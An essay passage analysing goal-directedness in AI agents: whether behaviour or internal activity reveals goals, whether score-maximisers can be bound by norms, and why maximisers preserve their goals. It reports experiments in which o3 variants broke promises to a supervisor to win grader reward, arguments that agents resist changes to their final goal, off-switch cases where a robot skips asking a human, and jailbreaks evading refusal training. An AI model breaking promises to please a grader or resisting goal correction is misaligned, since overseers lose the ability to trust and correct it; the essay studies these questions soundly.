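Even a well-designed test can mislead, since behaviour also depends on what a system can do and what it believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a language model to find its way to a goal square on a text-based map. The model made more wrong moves as the maps got larger and the walls denser, which shows a limit on its skill but is little evidence about its goal. They also put a useless key on some of the maps. The model picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The moves alone can't show whether the model had a minor goal of getting keys or mistakenly treated the key as useful for reaching the square.

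Amin and Singh showed that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, if the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and carries its goal perfectly into new environments. As Arghal and colleagues say, language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. But an experimenter can also change what a system believes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models pursue what their developers want or what the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, will reward. Both goals produce the same answer whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the experimenters trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the two differed. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means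 while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

The models came from different points in the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Behaviour came to depend much more on beliefs about the grader over the course of this run.

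The two authorities needed to have opposite preferences. In earlier trials that mentioned only one authority, the models tended to assume that the others would agree with it, so the results did not show which authority they were following. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

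This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a system track what earns reward. It does not refute Turner's main claim, which was about reward as a system's primary final goal. A model might follow the grader for the sake of approval itself, or because approval protects some other goal from further training. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish the two.

A system's internal activity can help identify its objective when its behaviour doesn't settle the question. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of small jobs to do in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, whose output indicated which job the model was about to start. About 90% of the time, they could get a correct description of the job in words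 from this output, several steps before the model began writing the code for it. When they copied the output into a run in which the model was writing in a different programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation in that language.

That result partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's worry that reading a goal from internal states depends on assumptions about what those states mean. The experimenters could see what the activity made the model do in a new setting, so they did not have to rely on their own label for it. But other parts of the model can also carry the information. When the experimenters cut the 122 heads off from the instructions, the model could still do most of the jobs, and its performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. More importantly, the experimenters knew what to look for because they had written the list of jobs, whereas nobody has such a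 list of the final goals that training might have produced.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues would say that the observer has made several choices before any of these experiments begins. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency, which says that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in light of them. They argue that applying any of these four conditions requires a further, arbitrary choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

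The boundary is the clearest example. A person feeling their way with a stick could count it as part of themselves or as part of their surroundings. An observer could likewise place the cleaning robot's reward counter inside the robot or outside it. Whether the robot is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model of the room. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour, since a trained policy responds differently to different images but always follows the same rule. An observer can exclude goals such as the zero reward, or the rock's supposed goal of rolling downhill, only by choosing a principle. Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave the exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

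They connect the choice of frame with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of stances. Someone could predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by supposing that it wants to win and will therefore make a good move. Dennett called this last method taking the intentional stance. For him, a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably. Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, have held that a goal also requires an internal representation, the kind of thing Sen Sharma and colleagues were looking for.

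An observer can choose to take the intentional stance, but whether it works depends on the system. Suppose someone says that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill, and the rock then stops at a low wall instead of going round it. They can reply that the rock wants to go only as far as gravity and walls allow, but attributing that goal adds nothing to what physics already predicts. The CoinRun agent usually reached the right-hand end even in layouts it had never seen, with enemies and gaps in new places. People who disagree about whether to call that a goal will still agree about where the character will finish.

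Speed also depends on a frame. A lorry may be travelling at 90 kilometres an hour relative to the road and at zero relative to a car keeping pace beside it. Each figure is a fact once the frame is fixed, and physicists know how to convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rule for agency, so the parallel is incomplete, but it shows that an answer can depend on a choice without being arbitrary.

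Their argument has more force when the question is whose standard it is. Whether the robot contains the standard by which it is trained depends on whether its boundary includes the reward counter. Language models raise the same difficulty. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that their model keeps rereading a goal from the instructions rather than carrying it forward from word to word. When they changed what the attention heads read partway through a task, the model switched to a different task. Whether the system contains its goal or gets it from outside depends on whether the instructions count as part of the system. No further test of the model's behaviour would settle this, so anyone who claims that a standard is a system's own needs a reason for drawing the boundary where they do.

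### Why a new goal is not a verdict on the old one

A system can learn a goal that differs from its training objective without having made up its own mind about that objective. The CoinRun agent learned to head for the right-hand end of the level, but it did not weigh the end against the coin and prefer the end. The coin was always at that end during training, and the agent's value estimates were much the same whether or not a coin was visible. There is no sign that the agent can compare its learned goal with its training objective, as an observer can.

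The same is true of the agents that still went for blue diamonds after their trainers had switched to red crosses. In Brown and Young's model, they kept the old value simply because nothing in the second stage of training lowered it, though one could describe them as loyal to their first objective or as resisting the second.

A learned goal could still play a part in judging an objective, because a system that has one goal and can also represent a different objective set for it has something to compare that objective with. The late version of o3 came closer to this than the agents in the mazes did. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty and worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer. It then made the promise and broke it. Its reasoning included both standards and it acted on one of them, but the published excerpt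 contains no assessment of whether the grader's approval was worth having. The model used that approval as a standard without evaluating it, much as the cleaning robot with the extra program used its test for double rewards.

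## Does maximising a score rule out being bound by norms?

A person who takes a promise seriously usually treats it as binding, not as one more item to weigh. If someone offers her £20 to break it, she won't work out whether £20 is enough. Sarma argues that no optimiser can be bound by a standard in this way, however capable it becomes. If she is right, an optimiser may also be unable to object to its objective, because it would have to weigh every objection on the objective's own scale.

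### Sarma's argument

Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. "Do not print this word" is a rule, and a programmer can write it into a system. "Do not assert what you lack the evidence for" is a norm. It applies in situations that nobody has foreseen, so she thinks no finite list of rules can replace it. In the March 2026 revision of her paper, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system governed by norms must have some boundaries that it will not trade for anything else.
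2. It must also be able to stop when something threatens one of those boundaries, and to stop because of the threat, whatever the score for carrying on.
3. An optimiser puts everything it values on one scale, so it will give up any value for enough of another.
4. An optimiser always takes the option with the highest score, so it has no way to stop that is independent of the score.
5. Therefore, an optimiser cannot be governed by norms.

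To illustrate trading, Sarma describes a system that gets 100 points for factual accuracy and will sacrifice it as soon as doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. To illustrate stopping, she imagines an aircraft whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot goes on calculating a course from the bad readings. A human pilot feels alarm and breaks off, and on Sarma's account the reason is not that breaking off scored higher than continuing.

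She also argues that the alarm cannot depend on reasoning. A monitor that reasons about whether the system is working relies on the same ability that may have failed, so it would need a second monitor to check it, and so on without end. The alarm must therefore interrupt the system directly, as pain makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove. She compares it to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs.

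The argument applies only to what Sarma calls constitutive optimisation, in which maximising an objective fully determines every change in the system's state. She counts language models trained on human feedback as examples. Their developers ask people to rank answers, fit a reward model that turns the rankings into a single number, and adjust the language model to raise that number. It is doubtful whether such models belong in her category, but her argument can first be tested on systems that clearly maximise a score.

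### What a single reward can represent

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which preferences this is true of.

They consider preferences between histories, meaning sequences of everything a system observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

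- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

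The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify maximising expected utility. They guarantee a utility for each complete history. Temporal indifference makes it possible to build that utility up one step at a time:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step.

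Some ordinary norms violate temporal indifference. Suppose the cleaning robot does Ann's room and then Ben's. It may clean thoroughly or quickly, as long as it cleans both rooms the same way. If the reward for each room depends only on how the robot cleans that room, the two fair plans have the same combined score as the two unfair plans, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So the fair plans can't both score higher than both unfair ones. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a general theorem: in any finite environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward depending only on the latest step can capture.

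But the designers can easily fix this by letting the reward for Ben's room depend on what the robot did in Ann's. A robot that maximises the new total will treat Ann and Ben equally. The problem was what the reward could take into account, so it does not show that an optimiser cannot be fair.

Abel and Ho also point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole set of rewards represents. In Sarma's example, the system gives up accuracy for 101 points of satisfaction because somebody chose a scoring scheme that allows it. If satisfaction could never exceed 50 points, a 100-point bonus for accuracy would rank every accurate answer above every inaccurate one.

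When the system is unsure whether a draft is accurate, it can again trade accuracy for satisfaction. Suppose accuracy earns a bonus of 100 points. One draft has a 90% chance of being accurate and would bring 10 points of satisfaction, while another has an 80% chance and would bring 30. Their expected scores are 100 and 110, so the system picks the draft that is less likely to be accurate. Raising the bonus to 1,000 reverses this choice, but the system will still accept a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of accuracy for more than 10 extra points of satisfaction.

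### Priorities that no benefit can outweigh

The same thing happens with very large penalties. Suppose an action has a benefit of 10 and a chance p of causing harm, with a penalty of 1,000,000. Its expected score is 10 − 1,000,000p, which is positive whenever p is below 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 200,000, the expected penalty is 5, so the system takes the action. A bigger finite penalty lowers this threshold but can't remove it. An infinite penalty doesn't help either, because any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so a one-in-a-billion risk would score the same as a certainty. Sarma also rejects infinite penalties, as mathematically unstable.

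Giving lexical priority to avoiding the harm removes the threshold. The system then compares its options by their chance of harm, and considers benefits only to break ties. If it can avoid the risk by doing nothing, it will refuse the action whether the benefit is 10 or 10 billion.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a short proof that such a priority breaks continuity. Take a clean room, a slightly less clean room and the harm. Continuity requires some gamble between the clean room and the harm to be exactly as good as the slightly less clean room. But any gamble that includes a chance of harm is worse than the slightly less clean room, and a gamble with no chance of harm is just the clean room, which is better. No gamble is therefore equally good, so by Bowling and colleagues' theorem, no single reward can represent this priority.

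When risk is involved, a system that maximises the expected total of one reward cannot have a boundary that no benefit outweighs. This supports the third step of Sarma's argument better than her own example does.

Some optimisers maximise a list of rewards instead of a single one. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences can violate continuity and still have a utility representation, provided they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. The utility is then a list of numbers compared in order, so a later number matters only when all the earlier ones are tied. If the list is safety followed by items collected, then (0.999, 5) ranks above (0.998, 500). Shakerinava and colleagues cite several existing algorithms that learn to maximise lists like this.

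Sarma replies that a lexicographic system, which works through such a list, must at some point stop improving the first value and turn to the second, and that this point shows how much of the first value it will trade away. This is a fair criticism of algorithms that allow some slack on the first value, but not of strict lexical priority, where the second value matters only when options tie exactly on the first. Even allowing slack isn't quite the same as trading one value for the other. A robot that tolerates a one-in-a-million risk will accept no more than that whether it gains ten items or ten million, whereas a system that was trading would accept more risk for a larger benefit.

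A more practical problem with strict priority is that nearly everything carries some risk. If driving across the room has a one-in-a-billion chance of tripping somebody and staying still has none, the robot will never move. If staying still is also slightly risky, the robot will spend all its effort on reducing tiny risks, because two estimated risks are hardly ever exactly equal. Allowing some slack for each action lets the robot move, but small risks add up. A million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million risk of causing the harm, have about a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

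In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a compromise with five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Large gaps between their weights maintain this order. Nayebi also caps the task reward, because an unlimited reward could eventually outgrow any finite weight. Nayebi proves that if the system learns these functions with small errors, its chance of violating a safety property stays within a bound. This guarantee isn't absolute, but it could be much more useful than an absolute boundary that paralyses the robot.

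### Limits on an average

Designers can also tell a system to maximise one score while keeping another above a limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why it is not generally possible to fold the limit into a single reward. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning problems.)

His example works equally well with a robot and a delicate rug. Three runs in four begin on the left of the rug, where the robot can either wait and get nothing or cross and get +1 for cleaning but −1 for care. The other runs begin on the right, where it gets +1 for both. The designers require care to average at least zero. If the robot always crosses from the left, care averages −0.5. The best it can do while meeting the requirement is cross in a third of the runs that begin on the left. Cleaning then averages 0.5 and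 care averages zero.

Now suppose the designers combine the scores by multiplying care by a weight λ and adding it to cleaning. Crossing is worth 1 − λ and waiting is worth 0. If λ is below 1 the robot always crosses, and if it is above 1 the robot always waits. If λ is exactly 1 both options score 0, so maximising the score doesn't make the robot cross a third of the time. No fixed weight produces the behaviour the designers want.

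Bowling and colleagues show that preferences of this kind can violate independence as well as continuity. Always waiting is better than always crossing, because always crossing breaks the limit. But if each policy is mixed with two parts of waiting, the mixture that includes crossing is within the limit and does more cleaning, so it becomes the better option.

The rug example shows that an optimiser can do without a fixed exchange rate, but it doesn't give Sarma the kind of boundary she wants, because the robot still damages the rug whenever its budget allows. A designer could forbid crossing altogether by removing it from the list of available actions, and the robot then couldn't choose it however high the score. Sarma would count that as an external filter.

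### Can an optimiser stop?

An optimiser can stop if stopping is one of its options. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs utility maximisers that obey a shutdown button, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models situations in which a system can defer a decision to a person. Suppose a robot has a plan with a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 7. Asking a person who will veto the plan if it is bad and allow it otherwise has an expected value of 9, so a robot that maximises expected value will ask.

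But if the person would also veto 30% of good plans, asking is worth only 6.3, and the robot goes ahead without asking. Sarma has this kind of case in mind when she distinguishes a robot that stops only because stopping is worth more, and so will carry on when the numbers change, from one that stops because continuing is impermissible.

A lexicographic optimiser that ranks obeying the stop button above everything else can do better, because no benefit from the task can make the robot carry on. The robot still chooses to stop by comparing options, so it doesn't meet Sarma's demand for an alarm that bypasses comparison. But if no competing consideration could change the result, it's hard to see what the robot would gain from bypassing the comparison.

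Sarma's case for a direct alarm rests on her regress argument, which isn't convincing because direct alarms fail too. Watchdog timers break, and people with nerve damage can leave a hand on a hot stove. A good monitor needs to be unlikely to fail at the same time as the system it watches, and a separate monitor can achieve this whether or not it reasons.

This alarm also seems to conflict with Sarma's account of norms. Pain works well for hot stoves because heat is easy to detect. Whether a lawyer has enough evidence to cite a case depends on the context, in ways that Sarma says no list of rules can capture. An alarm for missing evidence would have to respond to that context without any inference. An experienced lawyer might sense at once that a citation looks wrong, but she would have learned to do so through training, and Sarma would need to explain why a network could not learn something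 similar.

### Trained on a score, or run by one

Sarma's argument applies to language models only if they maximise a score when people use them. But a network trained by policy gradients need not calculate reward after training. A language model in use assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software either picks the most probable one or draws one at random. Picking the most probable word is a kind of maximisation, but it maximises probability, whereas the 100 and 101 points in Sarma's example were rewards.

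A network trained with those rewards might learn to weigh accuracy against satisfaction, as the training score allows. It might instead learn a goal that rules out this trade, and stop whenever it can't find a source, however disappointed the user would be.

Sarma herself makes this point about people. She answers the objection that humans are optimisers too by saying that the mechanisms evolution gave people work by their own logic, and that some in the front of the brain can override a reward. Her reply is reasonable, but the same could be true of networks shaped by gradient descent. She might say that networks have no mechanism for overriding anything, but researchers would have to examine networks to establish that, since it doesn't follow from the training method.

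This weakens Sarma's reply on refusal training, in which developers penalise a model for complying with harmful requests. She says that any disposition produced this way is by definition a weighted component of the reward function. But the reward function is part of the training process, not part of the network that has the disposition. She is right that refusal training doesn't guarantee a boundary, since users can often get round it with prompts known as jailbreaks. She argues that these prompts make compliance score higher than refusal. A simpler possibility is that the network learned to refuse in response to superficial cues, which these prompts avoid.

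Sarma's reply on constitutional training has the same gap. In this training, developers write down principles, a model judges answers by them, and the judgements feed into a reward. She objects that the principles end up in the same single number as everything else. That is true of the training signal, but it doesn't settle what the network learns from it.

Sarma's argument is stronger for filters, which block certain outputs after a model has produced them. A filter manages the model from outside and does not make the model itself responsive to norms. It is less clear whether the model and filter together could be responsive to norms, because the filter is then part of the system. Sarma also objects that a filter only catches what is on its list, but this objection works better against a list of banned phrases than against a trained classifier that can recognise new cases.

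### Would people pass the test?

Most people would refuse to run over a pedestrian to save five minutes. Many of them will still drive to the shop to save five minutes, although driving carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian. A system with a large finite penalty for killing would behave similarly. It is more plausible that norms of this kind allow small risks for ordinary benefits than that most drivers are not bound by the norm against killing. If so, the mathematics of continuity can't show that a system with a single reward is incapable of being bound by norms, though it does show that such a system would violate a norm for a large enough benefit.

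Human commitments also vary in strength. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, compares three vegans. One will eat meat when he is very hungry and there is nothing else to eat. Another would only if he were starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein regards all three as committed to veganism to different degrees. Sarma holds that a system which gives way under enough reward pressure never had a boundary, only a strong preference. If the same test applied to people, only the third vegan would have a norm.

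Sarma would reply that the other two can hold to their boundary but don't, whereas an optimiser gives way by mathematical necessity. But she also says that outside observation can show that a system lacks this ability, though never conclusively that it has it. For example, she treats a language model's invented citations as a sign that it can't stop. If a person can lapse and still have the ability, it isn't clear why a machine's lapses should prove that it doesn't.

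Fleig-Goldstein proposes the same test of commitment for people and machines. A system is resource-optimal if it pursues a goal as well as any system with the same limitations could. An experimenter changes those limitations, for example by allowing less time or giving misleading information, and checks whether the system adapts well enough to remain resource-optimal. The conditions under which it fails show the limits of its commitment. One system is more committed than another if it fails under only some of the conditions that make the other fail. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, such as a vegan who breaks the diet only out of politeness and one who breaks it only when a restaurant has nothing else.

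The test can also distinguish a weak commitment from a different norm. Two vegans might both eat meat on the island, one against her principles and the other because her principles make an exception for survival. More self-control might change what the first one does, but not what the second does, because she is already following her principles.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models have real but limited commitments. OpenAI's GPT-3 would often change its answer to 3 + 3 to 7 if the user insisted, while its successor GPT-4 kept answering 6. But the experimenter chooses the goal in this test, and any flexible pursuit of that goal counts as commitment. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it ordered more bread when it ran out. By the same reasoning, the cleaning robot would be committed to tipping out its bin if it found a new way to do so each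 time engineers locked the lid. The test is useful for measuring how firmly a system holds to a goal, but it can't distinguish another goal from a norm that limits what the system will do to achieve its goals.

### Keeping norms apart from the task

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design that builds this distinction in. They complain that most AI systems flatten the task and the norms into one policy, so that nobody can see which considerations led to an action or challenge them separately. GRACE divides the work:

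- A moral module uses explicit reasons to decide which types of action are permissible.
- A decision module, which can be almost any existing AI system, chooses the permissible action that best serves the task.
- A guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible type.
- A moral advisor, such as a person or a committee, corrects the reasons when the system goes wrong.

The running example is an AI therapist. It starts with a reason to protect private information and a reason to follow the patient's stated wishes, and gives priority to the second. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The module treats his location as private, so the system does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, and the module adds a reason to report danger that outranks privacy.

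Later, the patient sends a similar message and asks the system not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following his wishes, and the module does not rank one above the other. It passes both options to the decision module, which may consider how great the danger is, whether intervention would work and how each option would affect its task. If the decision module chooses to report the danger, the guard checks that the proposed number is an emergency number.

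Better task performance cannot justify an exception to the module's restrictions, so GRACE avoids the trade-off in Sarma's example. But where the reasons conflict and nobody has ranked them, the choice goes back to the optimiser, which may then settle a moral question by what suits its task. A patient would most want norms to guide the system in these cases.

Sarma says that GRACE confirms her argument, because its designers would not need a separate moral module if norms could govern an optimiser. That doesn't follow, because Jahn and colleagues separate the modules so that people can inspect, test and contest the system's reasons. A company may likewise separate its auditors from its sales staff without believing that sales staff are incapable of honesty. The complete system also comes fairly close to Sarma's own specification, since its guard blocks an action outright for breaching a boundary,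 not for scoring low. She leaves open, for each design, whether a component outside the optimiser could meet her criteria. So far, GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, and a full version is still in development.

Jahn and colleagues claim only that GRACE can act as if it were a moral agent, not that it is one. The advisor supplies GRACE's reasons and has the final say over them, although the design could allow the decision module to challenge them. If the advisor had insisted that privacy outranks everything else, the moral module would have kept protecting the patient's location.

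## Could an optimiser have reason to change its final goal?

GRACE's priorities change when its advisor corrects them. An optimiser without an advisor would need its own reason to give up its final goal, but according to a well-known argument, it will nearly always have reason to keep that goal.

### Why a maximiser keeps its goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking AI systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that they will protect those functions. For example, an agent that loves books would go on to destroy what it now values if it let an arsonist give it the goal of burning them. Bostrom calls this protective tendency goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, because an intelligent agent will readily change its instrumental goals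 when it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones.

Suppose an agent has the utility function u and could replace it with another, u′. If it maximises expected utility, it will make the change only if

E[u | adopt u′] > E[u | keep u]

Each side is the amount of u the agent expects after making that choice. Both sides use u because that is the function the agent has when it chooses. The right-hand side is normally at least as large. An agent that keeps u will later pick the available action it expects to bring the most u. An agent that has adopted u′ will pick from the same actions by a different measure, so it can expect no more u unless its predictions are better. Switching can therefore increase the expected amount of u only if the switch itself changes something, such as how other people behave.

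Let u be the number of paperclips that ever exist because of the agent. The agent expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 10 if it comes to value stamps instead, because it would then spend its time on stamps. So it keeps its goal. It may foresee that after the change it would make 5,000 stamps and value them highly, but stamps don't add to u.

Suppose a collector will hand over 2,000 paperclips if the agent really does come to love stamps. Switching brings 2,000 + 10 = 2,010 paperclips, which is more than 1,000, so the agent switches. It uses u to judge the offer, just as it did when it rejected the change with no paperclips on offer, and it hasn't found anything wrong with paperclips as a goal. If someone later asks it to switch back, it will decide by comparing how many stamps each choice would bring.

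Häggström (2021) gives a more dramatic version in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip within reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The captor can read the maximiser's program, so pretending to switch won't work. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

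Omohundro and Bostrom describe other exceptions. An agent might adopt a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and let others see this desire to deter them from attacking. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Its final goal might also be about its own goals, for example to become an agent motivated by compassion. In all these cases, the agent's present goal gives it reason to make the change.

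People don't always seem to work like this. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, predicting that they will come to love their child for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already value becoming someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent. Either explanation would make the decision fit the formula, but he also says that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are.

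### When a goal's terms stop making sense

The formula assumes that the agent knows what u means. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) denies that this can stay settled while the agent learns about the world. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine makes small pieces of bent wire until it has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. The pieces may no longer count as paperclips, because nobody could ever clip anything with them. A machine that decides they don't count has reason to stop well before that point.

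A designer might try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and a goal that uses such terms might need reinterpreting if the physics behind them turned out to be confused. One of his examples of an obsolete concept is phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had left instructions to remove the phlogiston from a room. A modern agent could report that there is none to remove. It could also open a window, since the chemist believed that air full of phlogiston would put out a candle and probably wanted fresh air.

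De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this sort of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. For example, an agent may have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by its programmers in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum model that doesn't treat atoms as basic, clearly defined objects, it can no longer apply the definition directly.

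De Blanc also works through a case small enough to calculate. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. Its utility function assigns a number to each of the four positions in its old model, but to none of the five in its new one.

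His solution is to translate each new position into a set of probabilities over the old ones. A program searches for translations in both directions that make the two models of the corridor agree as closely as possible on where a move will lead and what the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle position was a roughly even mixture of the old second and third positions. The agent can then score each new position by averaging the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. The right-hand end gets 1 and the other positions get 0, which is what most people would expect.

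The result would be less obvious if the agent's goal were to stand in the second position from the left. The same translation would then give a utility of 1 to the new second position and 0.503 to the middle one, but the original goal doesn't determine whether standing in the middle is half a success.

The argument for preserving goals doesn't help here, because the agent can't compare keeping u with changing it until it has decided what keeping u would now involve. It needs some other basis for that decision. In de Blanc's design, that basis comes from the programmers, who chose how to measure the fit between models. The agent is also trying to stay as faithful as it can to its old goal, and it need not have a view on whether that goal is good, just as a judge who has to use judgement to apply an old law about carriages to cars need not have a view on whether the law is good.

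Totschnig thinks an agent can reinterpret its goal so much that, for practical purposes, it decides for itself what its goal will be. He may be right that the agent's makers couldn't predict the outcome. That would make the agent hard to control, but the agent would still not have found fault with its goal.

### Does a final goal need a justification?

Totschnig's second argument, which he considers decisive, is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only because it serves some value, and is otherwise arbitrary. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it given the values it recognised. He argues that this holds whether values come from the world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. The argument looks weakest in the last case. If values come from an agent's will, and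 the machine wills the making of paperclips, it is unclear why it should find that goal arbitrary.

Asking for a value behind every goal also creates a regress problem. If the machine makes paperclips to keep offices tidy, then tidiness is its final goal and paperclips are only a means. Totschnig can ask what justifies tidiness, but if the answer is a further value, that value becomes the final goal. Eventually, either the justifications run out or the machine's values have to justify one another.

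Häggström relies on this to answer the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't see that protecting ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström says that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the conclusion true by definition. Whenever a system gives up a goal for a reason, an observer can say that the reason expresses its real final goal and the old one was a means. The same could be said of the packer if she gave up her quota because she cared about customers. So the argument for preserving goals shows only that if an advanced system drops its assigned goal for a reason, the reason must come from something else in the system. It doesn't rule out that the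 system will drop the goal.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig from the perspective of computer science. She agrees that AI systems may well change their utility functions, but for more ordinary reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent may change its goal by mistake. The paperclip maximiser might install a faster planning program, expecting to make 1,200 paperclips instead of 1,000, and the program might contain a fault that makes the maximiser value stamps instead. Agents with limited time may also settle for a plan that is good enough. If the maximiser accepts the first plan it expects to yield at least 900 paperclips, and a collector offers it 950 to change its goal, it may accept even though keeping its goal would have yielded 1,000.

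Dennis's examples refute the claim that a system with a utility function can never change it, but they don't give the system a reason against its goal. In the faulty-program case, the change is an accident. In the other case, the agent is still counting paperclips, only less carefully.

She also questions whether an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. Her example is an agent whose highest-level function is to serve humanity, and which takes up and drops lesser goals as circumstances change. It makes paperclips while offices need them, then moves on to something more useful. Totschnig would probably say that it lacks full autonomy because its highest-level function is fixed. Dennis doubts that this is obvious, since many people who watched the machine at work would call it autonomous. Her example also shows that "the goal was fixed" can describe very different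 systems. A system that can reject any lesser goal that fails to help people has far more room to criticise its goals than one that counts paperclips, although neither can reject its highest goal.

### Why expect a fixed goal at all?

The discussion so far has assumed an agent with a definite final goal. *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks why anyone should expect this of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In the usual picture, which the question calls a "wrapper", an outer process holds one permanent goal and decides when to use abilities such as planning or playing chess. But the system succeeds at tasks because of these abilities, since having the goal of maximising paperclips doesn't help it win at chess. People have powerful general abilities and no obvious wrapper. Their goals change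 over time, and they often welcome this.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* answers that training will tend to produce a wrapper. If training rewards success at one goal, any other goal will sometimes distract the system and lower its score, so training will gradually remove the other goals, the most distracting ones fastest. A robot that spends 5% of its time admiring carpets will collect roughly 5% fewer items than one that doesn't.

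But training can remove a competing goal only if pursuing that goal lowers the agent's score during training. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments kept gathering useless keys because keys had always been useful in training. Brown and Young's agents still valued blue diamonds after their trainers had switched to red crosses. Long enough training that covered every situation might have removed these leftover goals, but no real training covers every situation. A later review posted with the forum question goes further and argues that any pull towards a permanent outer goal is tiny compared with the influence of the training data and the goals people specify.

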